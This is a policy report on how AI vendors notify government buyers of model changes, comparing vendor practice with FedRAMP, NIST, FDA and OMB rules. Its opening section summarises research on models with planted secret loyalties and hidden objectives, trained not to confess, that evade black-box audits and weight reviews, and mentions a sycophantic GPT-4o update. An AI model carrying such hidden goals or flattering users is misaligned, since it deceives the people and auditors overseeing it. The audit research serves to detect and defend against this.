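All these tests assume that a slant will show up in ordinary answers. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry that a model's makers could train it to hide its slant. A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves a particular person or group but otherwise behaves normally. They argue that a small group could use very capable AI to seize power, and they want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single developer controls all those systems.

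Their argument is about systems more capable than people, but researchers can already study the auditing problem by planting hidden objectives in existing models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had one group train models with hidden objectives while other groups, who did not know the objectives, tried to find them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods that examined the model's internal calculations could recover a hidden objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

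Later audits with many more models had mixed results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Using only ordinary chat, it made a correct guess in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

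Those figures are fairly generous, since the investigator had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. The better tools also helped little with the hardest models, which had been trained on example conversations and trained more strongly not to confess. Looking inside the model was less useful here than it had been for Marks and colleagues. The best tools needed only the model's text, but they relied on ways of prompting that many commercial services don't offer.

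Lamerton and Roger studied a much narrower hidden behaviour. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would benefit one politician. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations and almost never in others. When the auditors did not know which politician to ask about, their fixed sets of prompts never uncovered the loyalty, even if the auditors knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When they knew the politician, their best technique worked 17% of the time.

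The auditors did better when they had the training data. A language model that read samples of it could pick out the harmful examples even when they were a small part of the data, though it made more mistakes as their share fell. Normally only the developer has that data.

Examining a model's weights can also help reveal undisclosed changes. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviewed a one-page summary of how each update had altered the weights. It flagged 40 of 47 updates containing a hidden rule that replaced internet addresses, and only 7 of 320 clean ones. If one update in a thousand contained such a rule, the reviewer would still raise about 26 false alarms for every genuine one. When the reviewer's instructions described the replacement as intended, it flagged only one of the 47. A vendor that supplies both the evidence and the explanation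 could therefore keep such a reviewer from flagging a hidden rule.

The main limit of a notice duty is that a company that planted a loyalty in a model on purpose would not announce it. It could send the required notice on time, describe the new version as better at summarising, and leave out the loyalty. If the loyalty was already there when the agency bought the model, there might be no later change to report or detect. Notice is useful against careless, secretive or busy vendors, which are probably far more common than vendors that plant loyalties. Against a dishonest vendor, a government would need independent auditors with access to the training data and weights, and even they could miss a loyalty with a narrow enough trigger.

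### What governments test

In 2025, GSA launched USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try models from several companies. Its console measures performance, safety and suitability for particular uses, according to FedTech (2025). David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, told a conference that agencies could compare models head to head and measure their biases (FedScoop). In its launch announcement, GSA presented the tests as a way to make informed decisions about adopting and customising models.

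GSA also has help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing institute within the standards agency NIST. GSA says CAISI will supply tools, advise on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and help test models in real federal work. FedScoop reported that the partnership began around the time of GSA's March 2026 draft contract clause, which proposed government tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content".

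These tools could form the basis of a good system for monitoring models after agencies have chosen them, but GSA would have to rerun the same questions on a schedule, keep the old answers and use samples large enough to detect modest changes. It might do this more cheaply than dozens of agencies working separately. GSA planned to begin recovering USAi's costs from its users in fiscal year 2027, according to CDO Magazine, and agencies may have less reason to run repeated tests if they have to pay for them.

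A central test also covers the model only as USAi runs it. An agency that buys the same model through a reseller may have a different system prompt and filters. Miao and colleagues' results suggest that even a trivial difference in settings can measurably change a model's answers, so the agency would still need to test the version it bought.

### From an alarm to an explanation

Suppose an hourly check at a benefits agency raises an alarm, and staff then find that slanted answers have risen from 10% to 15%. They have good evidence that the service changed and a rough measure of the effect, but they can't tell whether the developer retrained the model, the reseller edited its prompt or the cloud operator altered a filter.

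How a government should respond to an undisclosed change depends on whether it came from the reseller's prompt or from new weights. The reseller can delete a bad line from its prompt the same day, while new weights call for a full retest. The response also depends on whether the change was deliberate, because a developer will probably want to reverse a mistake but may not want to reverse an intended shift in the answers.

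Vendors could prove whether a model's weights have changed without asking to be trusted. Cai and colleagues recommend running models inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which software and weights it is using. In their trial with a small model, this reduced a busy server's total output by less than 3%. An agency could use the certificate to confirm that the weights were the same as last month's, but if they had changed, it could not tell from the certificate how the change affected the model's behaviour.

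Someone who detects a change from outside has to ask the company for details. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues wrote to providers about changes they had detected. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

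## What model vendors already tell customers about changes

Companies can be fairly open about the changes they plan, even when they won't explain a change an outsider has detected. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all publish release notes and announce when they will withdraw a model. An agency can usually find out when it will lose its current model, but it will learn very little about how the replacement answers contested questions.

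### Fixed names, moving names and notice periods

How much warning a customer gets depends partly on which model name its software uses. xAI has the clearest rule. A dated name refers to one release, which "will not be updated". The bare model name moves to each new stable version, and a name ending in "-latest" moves to the newest version of any kind. xAI recommends the moving names to most users because they bring new features automatically, but that is poor advice for an agency that wants to keep the version it has tested.

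Google promises less, writing that its stable models "usually don't change". It points model names ending in "-latest" to a new version with each release, after two weeks' notice by email, and that version can be an unfinished preview.

OpenAI promises the longest notice before retirement, at least six months for most models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models. xAI's guide to model names gives no minimum.

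Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud can choose whether a deployment moves automatically to each new default version or stays on one version until it retires, according to Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum. Microsoft gives customers of Azure Government, its separate cloud for US public bodies, at least 60 days' notice under separate terms. Google Cloud, which sells Gemini to businesses, has different rules from Google's interface for developers.

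| Service | Name that should stay fixed | Name that moves | Notice before retirement | Requests for a retired model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated name | "-latest" names | 6 months; 3 for chat and other variants; sometimes 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | Version name, with a date on older models | Undated names of older models, which retire with the dated ones | 60 days | Fail |
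| Google, developer interface | Stable name | "-latest" names | 2 weeks for previews; 0 to 29 days for recent stable models | Often go to a newer model |
| Google Cloud | Stable name | Auto-updated names | Date announced once the next stable version is out | Usually fail |
| xAI | Dated name | Bare and "-latest" names | No stated minimum | Go to a newer model |
| Azure, commercial | Deployment set to one version | Deployment set to update | Date set at launch, 18 months ahead | Standard deployments upgrade automatically |
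| Azure Government | As above | As above | 60 days | Standard deployments upgrade automatically; reserved capacity does not |

### How much notice customers actually get

In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post for corporate buyers, Zava (2026) reported that Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Anthropic's deprecation page lists both dates. Customers had 61 days' notice, one day more than the 60-day minimum.

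Anthropic recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement and promises to keep it available until at least 28 September 2027. These promises normally run for a year from release, so Sonnet 5.5 was probably released two days before the notice went out. Few customers could have tested it earlier.

Anthropic gave about six months' notice for the model retirements it announced in the first half of 2025. For every retirement it has announced since December 2025, it has given 60 to 62 days.

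OpenAI doesn't always give its own minimum of six months' notice. On 14 October 2026 it announced that dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, 92 days later. Its schedule gives no reason. GPT-5 got the full six months, from 11 June to 11 December, but OpenAI changed the recommended replacement during that time. A reply to a customer on its forum, in *Clarification needed*, quoted a schedule that listed GPT-5.5. By 18 November the schedule listed GPT-6.1 Sol. An agency that had promptly tested GPT-5.5 would have had to test again to use the newly recommended model.

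OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to run an old model after its shutdown date. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again, which might one day let an auditor rerun a decision made with an old model. Neither arrangement gives ordinary customers a right to stay on the old version.

### When the name stays and the model changes

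Choosing a stable model no longer reliably protects a buyer from redirected requests. It would have done so in May 2025, when the Gemini model that Google redirected was a preview. But on 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. All four were stable models, and 3.7 Flash was eight weeks old. Google's changelog contained no earlier warning, although customers may have received emails. A few months before, Google's guide to model names had used "gemini-3.5-flash" as its example of a stable name to build on.

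Google gave more warning for its next redirects. On 2 November it announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to 3.8 Flash from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. In September, though, Google had told customers that the 2.5 models were not deprecated. Google released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on 13 October, and on 1 December it announced that requests for Argon would go to another model from 15 December.

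xAI has done the same with a dated name. Since 15 May 2026, requests for "grok-4-0709" have gone to Grok 4.3 at low reasoning effort. In xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, the company assured customers that they did not need to change their code "to avoid breakage". It's true that the software keeps running. But an agency that chose the dated name to keep its tested model is now using one it may never have tested, and xAI's promise not to update a dated release evidently ends when the release retires.

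An agency that pins a model version therefore needs the vendor to promise that the weights will not change and to commit to what happens when the version is retired. At OpenAI and Anthropic, requests to a retired version fail. This could take a benefits chatbot offline for a morning, but the agency would find out about the retirement.

### Clouds and resellers set their own dates

An agency that buys a model through a cloud provider can't rely on the developer's retirement schedule. In June 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 for retirement from its commercial cloud on 14 October, three months before OpenAI's date. Amazon customers have to check which service they bought, because Anthropic's dates apply to Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, but not to Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon sets the dates. Anthropic advises all cloud customers to look up the dates rather than wait for an email.

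Automatic upgrades can also prevent an agency from testing a new version before it takes effect. Microsoft publishes its upgrade schedule in advance and upgrades one region at a time, but it may upgrade a region before customers there can set up the new version separately. A customer whose data must stay in that region might then be unable to test the new version on real files first. In Azure Government, Microsoft moved standard deployments of an early GPT-4o version to GPT-4.1 when it retired the old version on 31 March 2026.

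Microsoft sends retirement notices to people with certain roles on the customer's cloud account, such as owner or reader. In many agencies these will be technical staff, so the official who signed the contract may never see the notice.

Other resellers withdraw models even earlier. GitHub (2026) gave 32 days' notice that its Copilot coding assistant would drop Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1 September, three months before Anthropic retired it. The German reseller T-Systems, in *Scheduled for Retirement*, gave 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic will keep until at least the following June. Databricks, a data company that also resells models, announced that it would redirect Gemini 3.6 Flash requests to 3.8 Flash from 19 November. A contract that only obliges the reseller to forward the developer's notices would not cover any of these changes.

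Google's developer interface and Google Cloud can give customers different information about when a model will be retired. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer found no shutdown date for the model on the developer interface but a date of 20 October 2026 on Google Cloud, and asked whether one of them was a mistake.

### What release notes cover

Release notes mostly describe what customers can build and what it costs. Between early October and 23 November 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced new models, regions, prices and bug fixes, some in great detail. None of the entries reported a change to a system prompt or to the way a model handles political or moral questions. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers is similar. Its November entries cover new models and features such as outgoing phone calls.

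xAI's *Release Notes* have one entry for July 2025, the month of the "MechaHitler" posts, and it announces Grok 4. The notes are for the programming interface, and xAI made those prompt edits elsewhere, so this isn't a broken promise. But a customer who relied on the notes would have learned nothing about the edits. The notes also have no entry for the May 2026 retirement, which xAI explained on a separate page.

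Vendors have also recently announced changes that remove features outside testers use. xAI's newer models ignore requests for token probabilities, which the cheapest hourly check needs. Google has deprecated the temperature setting, which controls randomness, and Anthropic has withdrawn it for its recent models, so testers can't run the border-input test as designed on a recent Claude model. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service, where customers could store and run their own tests, to close on 30 November 2026. These changes have made monitoring harder, though there's no sign that any of the companies meant to prevent it.

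On 30 October 2026, Google Cloud began letting customers log every request to Gemini and Claude models. The log includes the model's name and the time taken, but not the text. An agency could use it to find out which model wrote a particular answer.

### Published prompts and specifications

Anthropic has published dated system prompts for its Claude chat apps since August 2024, and xAI publishes Grok's. OpenAI and Google have generally kept the prompts for ChatGPT and Gemini private.

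Two developers also publish long accounts of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has issued dated revisions since. The Spec sets out which instructions take priority and how a model should handle subjects such as politics. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, replacing a much shorter list of principles from 2023. The constitution explains the character and values Anthropic is trying to give the model, and Anthropic uses it in training.

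A published specification describes how the developer wants a model to behave, but training may not produce that behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 included the instruction "Don't be sycophantic". Two months later, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered people. Comparing the specification before and after the update would not have explained the model's new behaviour. A developer may also revise the specification months before it trains a model on the revision. Prompts, filters and routers also affect the answers.

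Anthropic's constitution may not cover the products that governments buy. Anthropic said when it published the document that it covered general-access Claude models, and that some models trained for specialised uses did not fully fit it. A defence or intelligence agency would need to ask which kind it was getting.

Still, an agency can cite a dated specification when a model departs from it. If the specification calls for balance and the model starts taking sides on rent control, the agency can report a fault instead of debating what counts as neutral. A revision to the specification's political sections is also the closest thing to public notice of opinion-directed fine-tuning, because it shows what the developer intends.

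The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because the criteria and the set of companies changed. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The scores also cover training data, computing power and the effects of a model's use, so they are a weak guide to how well a company warns its customers of changes. xAI, for example, publishes its prompts unusually openly despite its low score.

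### Reasons for keeping details private

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The commercial reason is easy to believe, since a rival could save a lot of money by copying a successful method. The safety argument is strongest for withholding details of filters.

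Neither reason applies strongly to an instruction about which news sources a model should distrust, because it would give a competitor little advantage and isn't needed to build a weapon. A developer could also share unpublished details with a government customer in confidence, including the purpose of a round of fine-tuning and samples of the examples used.

### Who would learn of which change

A customer on a pinned version is fairly well protected while the pin lasts. Edits to the developer's chat prompts normally don't affect that version, and neither does new fine-tuning if the developer keeps its promise to leave the version unchanged. When the version is retired, the customer will usually hear about the change, though perhaps only from a changelog entry that day. The customer will not normally hear whether the developer trained the new version towards different opinions. If a reseller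 adds its own prompt, the pin doesn't protect against edits to that prompt.

Someone using a chat product gets much less information about changes. They may notice a version change when a name disappears from the menu, but 9to5Google (2025) reported that Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 without any signal in the Gemini app. They could find some prompt edits at Anthropic or xAI by comparing published files, but would probably miss edits at OpenAI or Google. Fine-tuning meant to change a model's opinions would be the hardest change to discover if the model kept its name, because none of these companies routinely announces it.

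## How other software and medical devices handle change notice

Model vendors set their own retirement periods and decide what goes into their release notes. Public buyers and regulators already impose rules about changes to other products and to the security of the cloud services that carry language models. Those rules cover questions that a notice duty for models would also have to settle, such as which changes to exempt and what to do in an emergency. But they are meant to prevent security breaches, outages and injuries, and a developer can change a model's opinions without causing any of these.

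### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Many IT departments, including government ones, follow ITIL, a set of guidance on running IT services. ITIL sorts changes by risk and urgency. A standard change is a low-risk job that staff do often, such as adding a user account. Managers approve the procedure once, and staff repeat it without asking again. A normal change needs its own assessment, approval and place in the schedule. An emergency change, such as a patch for a flaw that attackers are already using, gets faster approval, and staff finish some of the paperwork afterwards.

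ITIL sets no notice periods, so each organisation chooses its own. Much then depends on how staff classify a change. A department that treats prompt edits as standard changes, because they are only text, would allow an instruction on a contested topic to be added without review.

### NIST's security controls

Federal agencies choose their security controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. Control CM-3, which FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces, requires an organisation to decide which types of change it will control. The organisation must review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it "with explicit consideration for security and privacy impact analyses", and keep a record. CM-4 requires staff to do these analyses before the change takes effect. NIST's commentary, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, mentions change advisory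 boards as one way to organise the review and extends the control to unscheduled and unauthorised changes.

If an organisation put system prompts on its list of controlled items, it would have a record of who changed which line and when, whatever the line was about. The catalogue also has a control called dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a change. That control might have stopped the xAI employee who edited Grok's prompt alone in February 2025, but FedRAMP doesn't include it in the baseline for any class of cloud service.

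SA-10 applies to the company that develops a system. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 SA-10* summarises it as allowing only changes the buying organisation has approved and requiring the developer to document their possible effects on security and privacy. Tarleton State University's *SA-10* rule, for example, allows only "university or unit-approved changes". On paper, this gives the buyer a right to refuse changes, which is much stronger than a right to be notified of them.

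NIST's SA-10 control is probably weaker in practice for a language model. The buyer chooses which stages of a system's life it covers, and according to NIST's commentary, quoted by Open Security Architecture, the developer's help during day-to-day operation depends partly on the contract. A developer that serves thousands of customers from one set of weights also can't easily let each one veto an update.

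### FedRAMP's notice periods

FedRAMP has the most exact timetable. Its rules cover significant changes, meaning those likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* takes this wording from a NIST standard. The cloud provider categorizes each change and must keep records of how it decided. The table gives the periods in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), which took its current form on 24 June 2026.

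| Category | Typical case | When the provider must give notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, fixes and tuning | Never |
| Adaptive | Larger updates that need some planning and checking | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Replacing a critical outside service | Initial plans 30 business days before starting; final plans 10 business days before; again within 5 business days after finishing, and within 5 after verification |
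| Certification class change | Moving the whole service to another class | Needs a new assessment |
| Emergency | Any significant change made during an incident | Afterwards, with all the usual documents |

Suppose the benefits agency's cloud provider switches to a new model on Monday 1 March 2027. If the switch is adaptive, the provider can wait until 15 March to tell the agency. If it is transformative, the provider must give the agency its initial plans by 14 January and its final plans by 12 February. These deadlines are counted in working days, excluding weekends and federal holidays.

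FedRAMP's examples suggest that most new models will count as adaptive changes. FedRAMP puts "adding models to existing approved AI services" in that category, as long as federal data does not reach new services. An agency could therefore use a successor model for two weeks before the provider had to give notice of it. An AI feature that handles federal data in a new way, for instance by training on it, is a transformative change.

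These are duties to inform. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* lets providers make most significant changes without government approval, and the agency officials who authorise a service are expected to account for the risk. FedRAMP can require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval or wait longer before making changes.

The required contents would suit a notice about a model quite well. The provider must give the reason for the change, its effect on customers, a copy of the impact analysis and the name of the person who approved it. It must also keep 12 months of notices available in a machine-readable format, so an official reviewing an old decision could look up what changed around that date. Existing services must follow the rules from 1 January 2027, but those on the older of FedRAMP's two certification routes have a grace period until 1 June.

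### Advance approval for medical devices that learn

The closest comparison with a language model comes from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical devices in the US. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA generally requires a new submission for changes to a device already on sale if they could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if they are major changes to its intended use. A company that retrained its software every few months could spend much of its time filing submissions. In 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker get approval for future changes when it first applies to sell the device.

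FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what to file and illustrates it with hypothetical devices. One monitors a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level in intensive care and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable.

The plan first describes each intended change. Here the maker wants to retrain the model on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms. A modification protocol then sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The protocol also sets the criteria for passing in advance. False alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the device catches, must stay within a stated margin of the original device's. Finally, an impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control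 the risks.

If the retrained model passes, the maker can release it without going back to FDA, but the maker updates the labelling and tells users. If the model misses too many emergencies, the maker can't release it under the plan. FDA also wants makers to keep the test data away from the people developing the device, so that nobody can tune the model to the test. It suggests makers consider whether users may decline an update and whether the old version can be restored.

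The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A device changed in breach of its plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can seek to seize it or get a court injunction.

A predetermined change control plan can't extend a device to a new intended use, and FDA advises makers to include only a few specific changes that they can test. FDA's current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, an authorised plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". This limit matters for language models because developers replace them often.

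At least one company has carried out such an update, on Fibresolve, a model that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a scarring disease of the lungs). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). The developers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. Before release, they checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

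Most AI medical devices are authorised without a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The studies probably selected devices differently, since 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 of Dabek's 43 for 2023 and 2025 combined. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, says that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation.

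Even approved plans can be vague about notice. Dabek's group found that 74% of them included a plan for notifying users. Of those, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, 30% on writing to users directly and 18% on release notes. Some used several methods.

### Four changes under each set of rules

None of these rules lists a change of opinion or tone as a trigger. ITIL's categories depend on risk to the service, which IT staff usually take to mean disruption. NIST and FedRAMP look for an effect on security or privacy. FDA looks for an effect on safety or effectiveness, a new intended use or, under a plan, a failed test. These triggers were enough for most of the products these bodies had in mind. Payroll software doesn't express political opinions, for example, and a heart monitor's tone of voice doesn't matter much. But in July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to assume that the media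 are biased, a change that didn't expose anyone's data or take any servers offline.

The table applies the rules to four changes. The classifications are interpretations, since none of the rules mentions these cases directly. The FDA column assumes that the model is part of a medical device.

| Change | ITIL | NIST CM-3 and CM-4 | FedRAMP | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling fix in a prompt | Standard; no notice | A record, if prompts are controlled items | Routine or not significant; no notice | Internal record; no filing |
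| New instruction on a contested topic | Normal if the department counts slant as a risk, otherwise standard; notice on its own timetable | Review before the change, but probably no security or privacy effect to find | Probably not significant; no notice | New filing before release if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness; otherwise internal record |
| Opinion-directed fine-tuning | Normal; notice on the department's own timetable | Same as for the new instruction, unless the training data raises privacy concerns | Adaptive at most, so up to 10 business days afterwards; transformative if it newly trains on federal data, so 30 business days before | Within a plan only if the plan describes it and it passes the tests; otherwise same as for the new instruction |
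| Successor model | Normal; notice on the department's own timetable | Analysis before the switch | Usually adaptive, so up to 10 business days afterwards; transformative if it involves a critical new outside service, so 30 business days before | Usually a new filing before release, since few plans could describe it closely enough |

FedRAMP's results are odd for someone worried about a model's values. An agency may get six weeks' warning if a reseller moves the benefits chatbot to another developer's model, because federal data then goes to a new company. But the agency may hear nothing if the existing developer retrains its model to be more critical of welfare spending, because the data stays where it was.

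Changing the trigger would not require a new system. CM-3 already lets an organisation choose which changes to control, and an agency could add a question about contested subjects to the impact analysis. FedRAMP allows providers to put extra information in their notices. But there is no test of a model's opinions with an agreed passing mark, comparable to the heart monitor's margin for missed emergencies.

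### Whether models change too often for such rules

The obvious objection is that developers update models constantly and often can't predict the effects. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* raises a similar objection to European plans to copy the American scheme.

That article points out that a plan covers only the changes a maker can foresee when applying, and makers of innovative AI often can't foresee them. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) raises the same difficulty for generative AI, where a change may come from the model, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the filters.

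Sorting changes into tiers solves much of the problem of frequent updates. Most edits to a prompt concern tools and formatting, and a contract could exempt those edits as FedRAMP exempts routine patches. Agreed tests help with the rest, because the parties only have to settle what an update must not do, rather than predict what it will do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, praises FDA's plans because they set the bounds of acceptable change in advance, so that nobody has to review every modification.

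If an update passes whenever a test finds no significant difference, a vendor could pass by testing very little. Suppose the benefits agency and its vendor agree that an update may not raise the share of slanted answers by more than five percentage points. Staff put 100 contested questions to each version, and each gives 10 slanted answers. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, but a sample that small would miss many real changes.

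The heart monitor's maker has to pass a non-inferiority test, which puts the burden the other way round. The vendor must show that any worsening is smaller than the agreed margin. The largest rise still consistent with the results is roughly

*d* + 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

where *d* is the observed rise, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of slanted answers before and after the update, and *n* is the number of answers from each version. With 100 answers each, this comes to 0 + 1.96 × √(0.0009 + 0.0009), or about 8.3 points. That is above the five-point limit, so the update fails for lack of evidence. With 600 answers each, the figure falls to about 3.4 points and the update passes. The vendor now has a reason to test thoroughly.

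Someone also has to grade the answers, and a vendor will want to use another language model for that. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance on plans sets no thresholds for validating such a grader. If a contract relied on a model's grades, people would need to check a sample of them.

Opacity is harder to deal with, because a device maker may know as little about its supplier's model as a reseller does. FDA took up the problem in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes no policy and was open for comment until 19 October. FDA was considering options ranging from a note in the maker's own records to authorisation before the change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).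 FDA also asked how makers could detect updates to somebody else's model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists contract terms and technical controls among the possibilities.

One idea in FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices would suit government buyers when vendors withhold information as trade secrets. A model's developer could send FDA a confidential file about the model, and device makers could, with permission, refer to the file without seeing it. The file might include "update notification commitments", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Submitting a file would be voluntary, though, and FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose.

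In 2024 Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, suggested that device makers rerun a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes to a cloud company's model. Innolitics sells this kind of work, but the suggestion is sensible and doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. It would work less well for a router that changes a little every day, because each night's result could pass while the small changes added up. Comparing each result with that of the version the agency first approved, as well as with the previous night's, would reduce that risk.

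### Whether change control prevents failures

The best-known evidence comes from commercial software, and it doesn't support heavy approval. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, analysed four years of surveys of people who build and run software. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board delivered changes more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure, and their changes failed about as often as other teams'. Teams whose members reviewed each other's work, or that had no approval process, performed better overall. The 2019 *State of DevOps* report, by Forsgren and colleagues, again found no sign that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

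These are correlations in what people reported about their own teams. An organisation with fragile systems may adopt an approval board because its changes keep failing, which would make boards look less useful than they are. The surveys also counted a change as failed if it caused a problem such as an outage or had to be reversed, so a prompt edit that worked smoothly but made every answer about rent control more hostile to tenants would have counted as a success.

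The findings are a fair argument against making an agency board approve every prompt edit. They apply less to notice, because a vendor can inform an agency without waiting for an answer. A long waiting period could still do some of the same damage. If a vendor must wait 30 days before each change, it may combine ten changes into one release, and the agency will then struggle to find out which one altered the model's answers.

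Research on medical devices has so far mostly counted and described plans. Neither Dabek's study nor the 2024 count compares failures in devices with and without a plan. Such a comparison would be difficult because, according to *AEGIS*, FDA's adverse event database doesn't capture gradual declines in a model's performance, which are not reportable events.

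## United States federal purchasing rules

Federal rules on buying language models come closer to addressing values than FedRAMP or the FDA does, because they explicitly mention bias, truthfulness and neutrality. But most concern what a vendor must show an agency before the sale. Among the main federal instruments, only the GSA clause sets deadlines for telling a buyer that a model has changed.

### The first memoranda and the 2025 executive order

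The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, instructs agencies through numbered memoranda. M-24-18, issued in 2024 under President Biden, covered AI purchases. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-22, which includes provisions on vendors that add AI features or components to a product already under contract. A new "summarise" button would fit that description, but a retrained model behind an existing button would fit it less well, and an edited prompt would hardly fit it.

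On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which made the values of language models part of federal purchasing policy. The order has two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires them to be neutral, and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or they are readily accessible to the user.

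That exception gives developers some reason to disclose their instructions. A company that instructs its model to treat certain newspapers as unreliable could argue that it complies as long as users can read the instruction. The argument would fail if the company changed the instruction and left the old text on its website. The ban also depends on intent, so it does not cover a slant that appears by accident during training.

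### What M-26-04 requires vendors to disclose

OMB's memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), explained how agencies should apply the order. OMB told agencies to include terms on both principles in every new solicitation or order for a language model. They should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend a contract.

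Every agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way to report answers that violate the principles

System prompts are instead in a second list, of extra information that an agency may request if it decides that the planned use warrants it. The same list includes the types of output that filters restrict, the results of the vendor's bias tests, and any prompts, fine-tuning or filters that a reseller has added to another company's model. Vought notes that agencies may want this extra documentation for models that the public uses, such as the benefits agency's chatbot.

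An agency that made only the required requests would get a description of the product as it was at the time of purchase. Developers normally write a new model card for a new model, so the card might help after a version change but would seldom help after a prompt edit.

In footnote 13 of M-26-04, Vought writes that agencies should "consider" requiring updated disclosures when a vendor integrates new enhancements, features or components. An agency can therefore follow M-26-04 in full without asking vendors to disclose any later change. The footnote sets no deadline for updated disclosures, so an agency that requires them would have to choose one.

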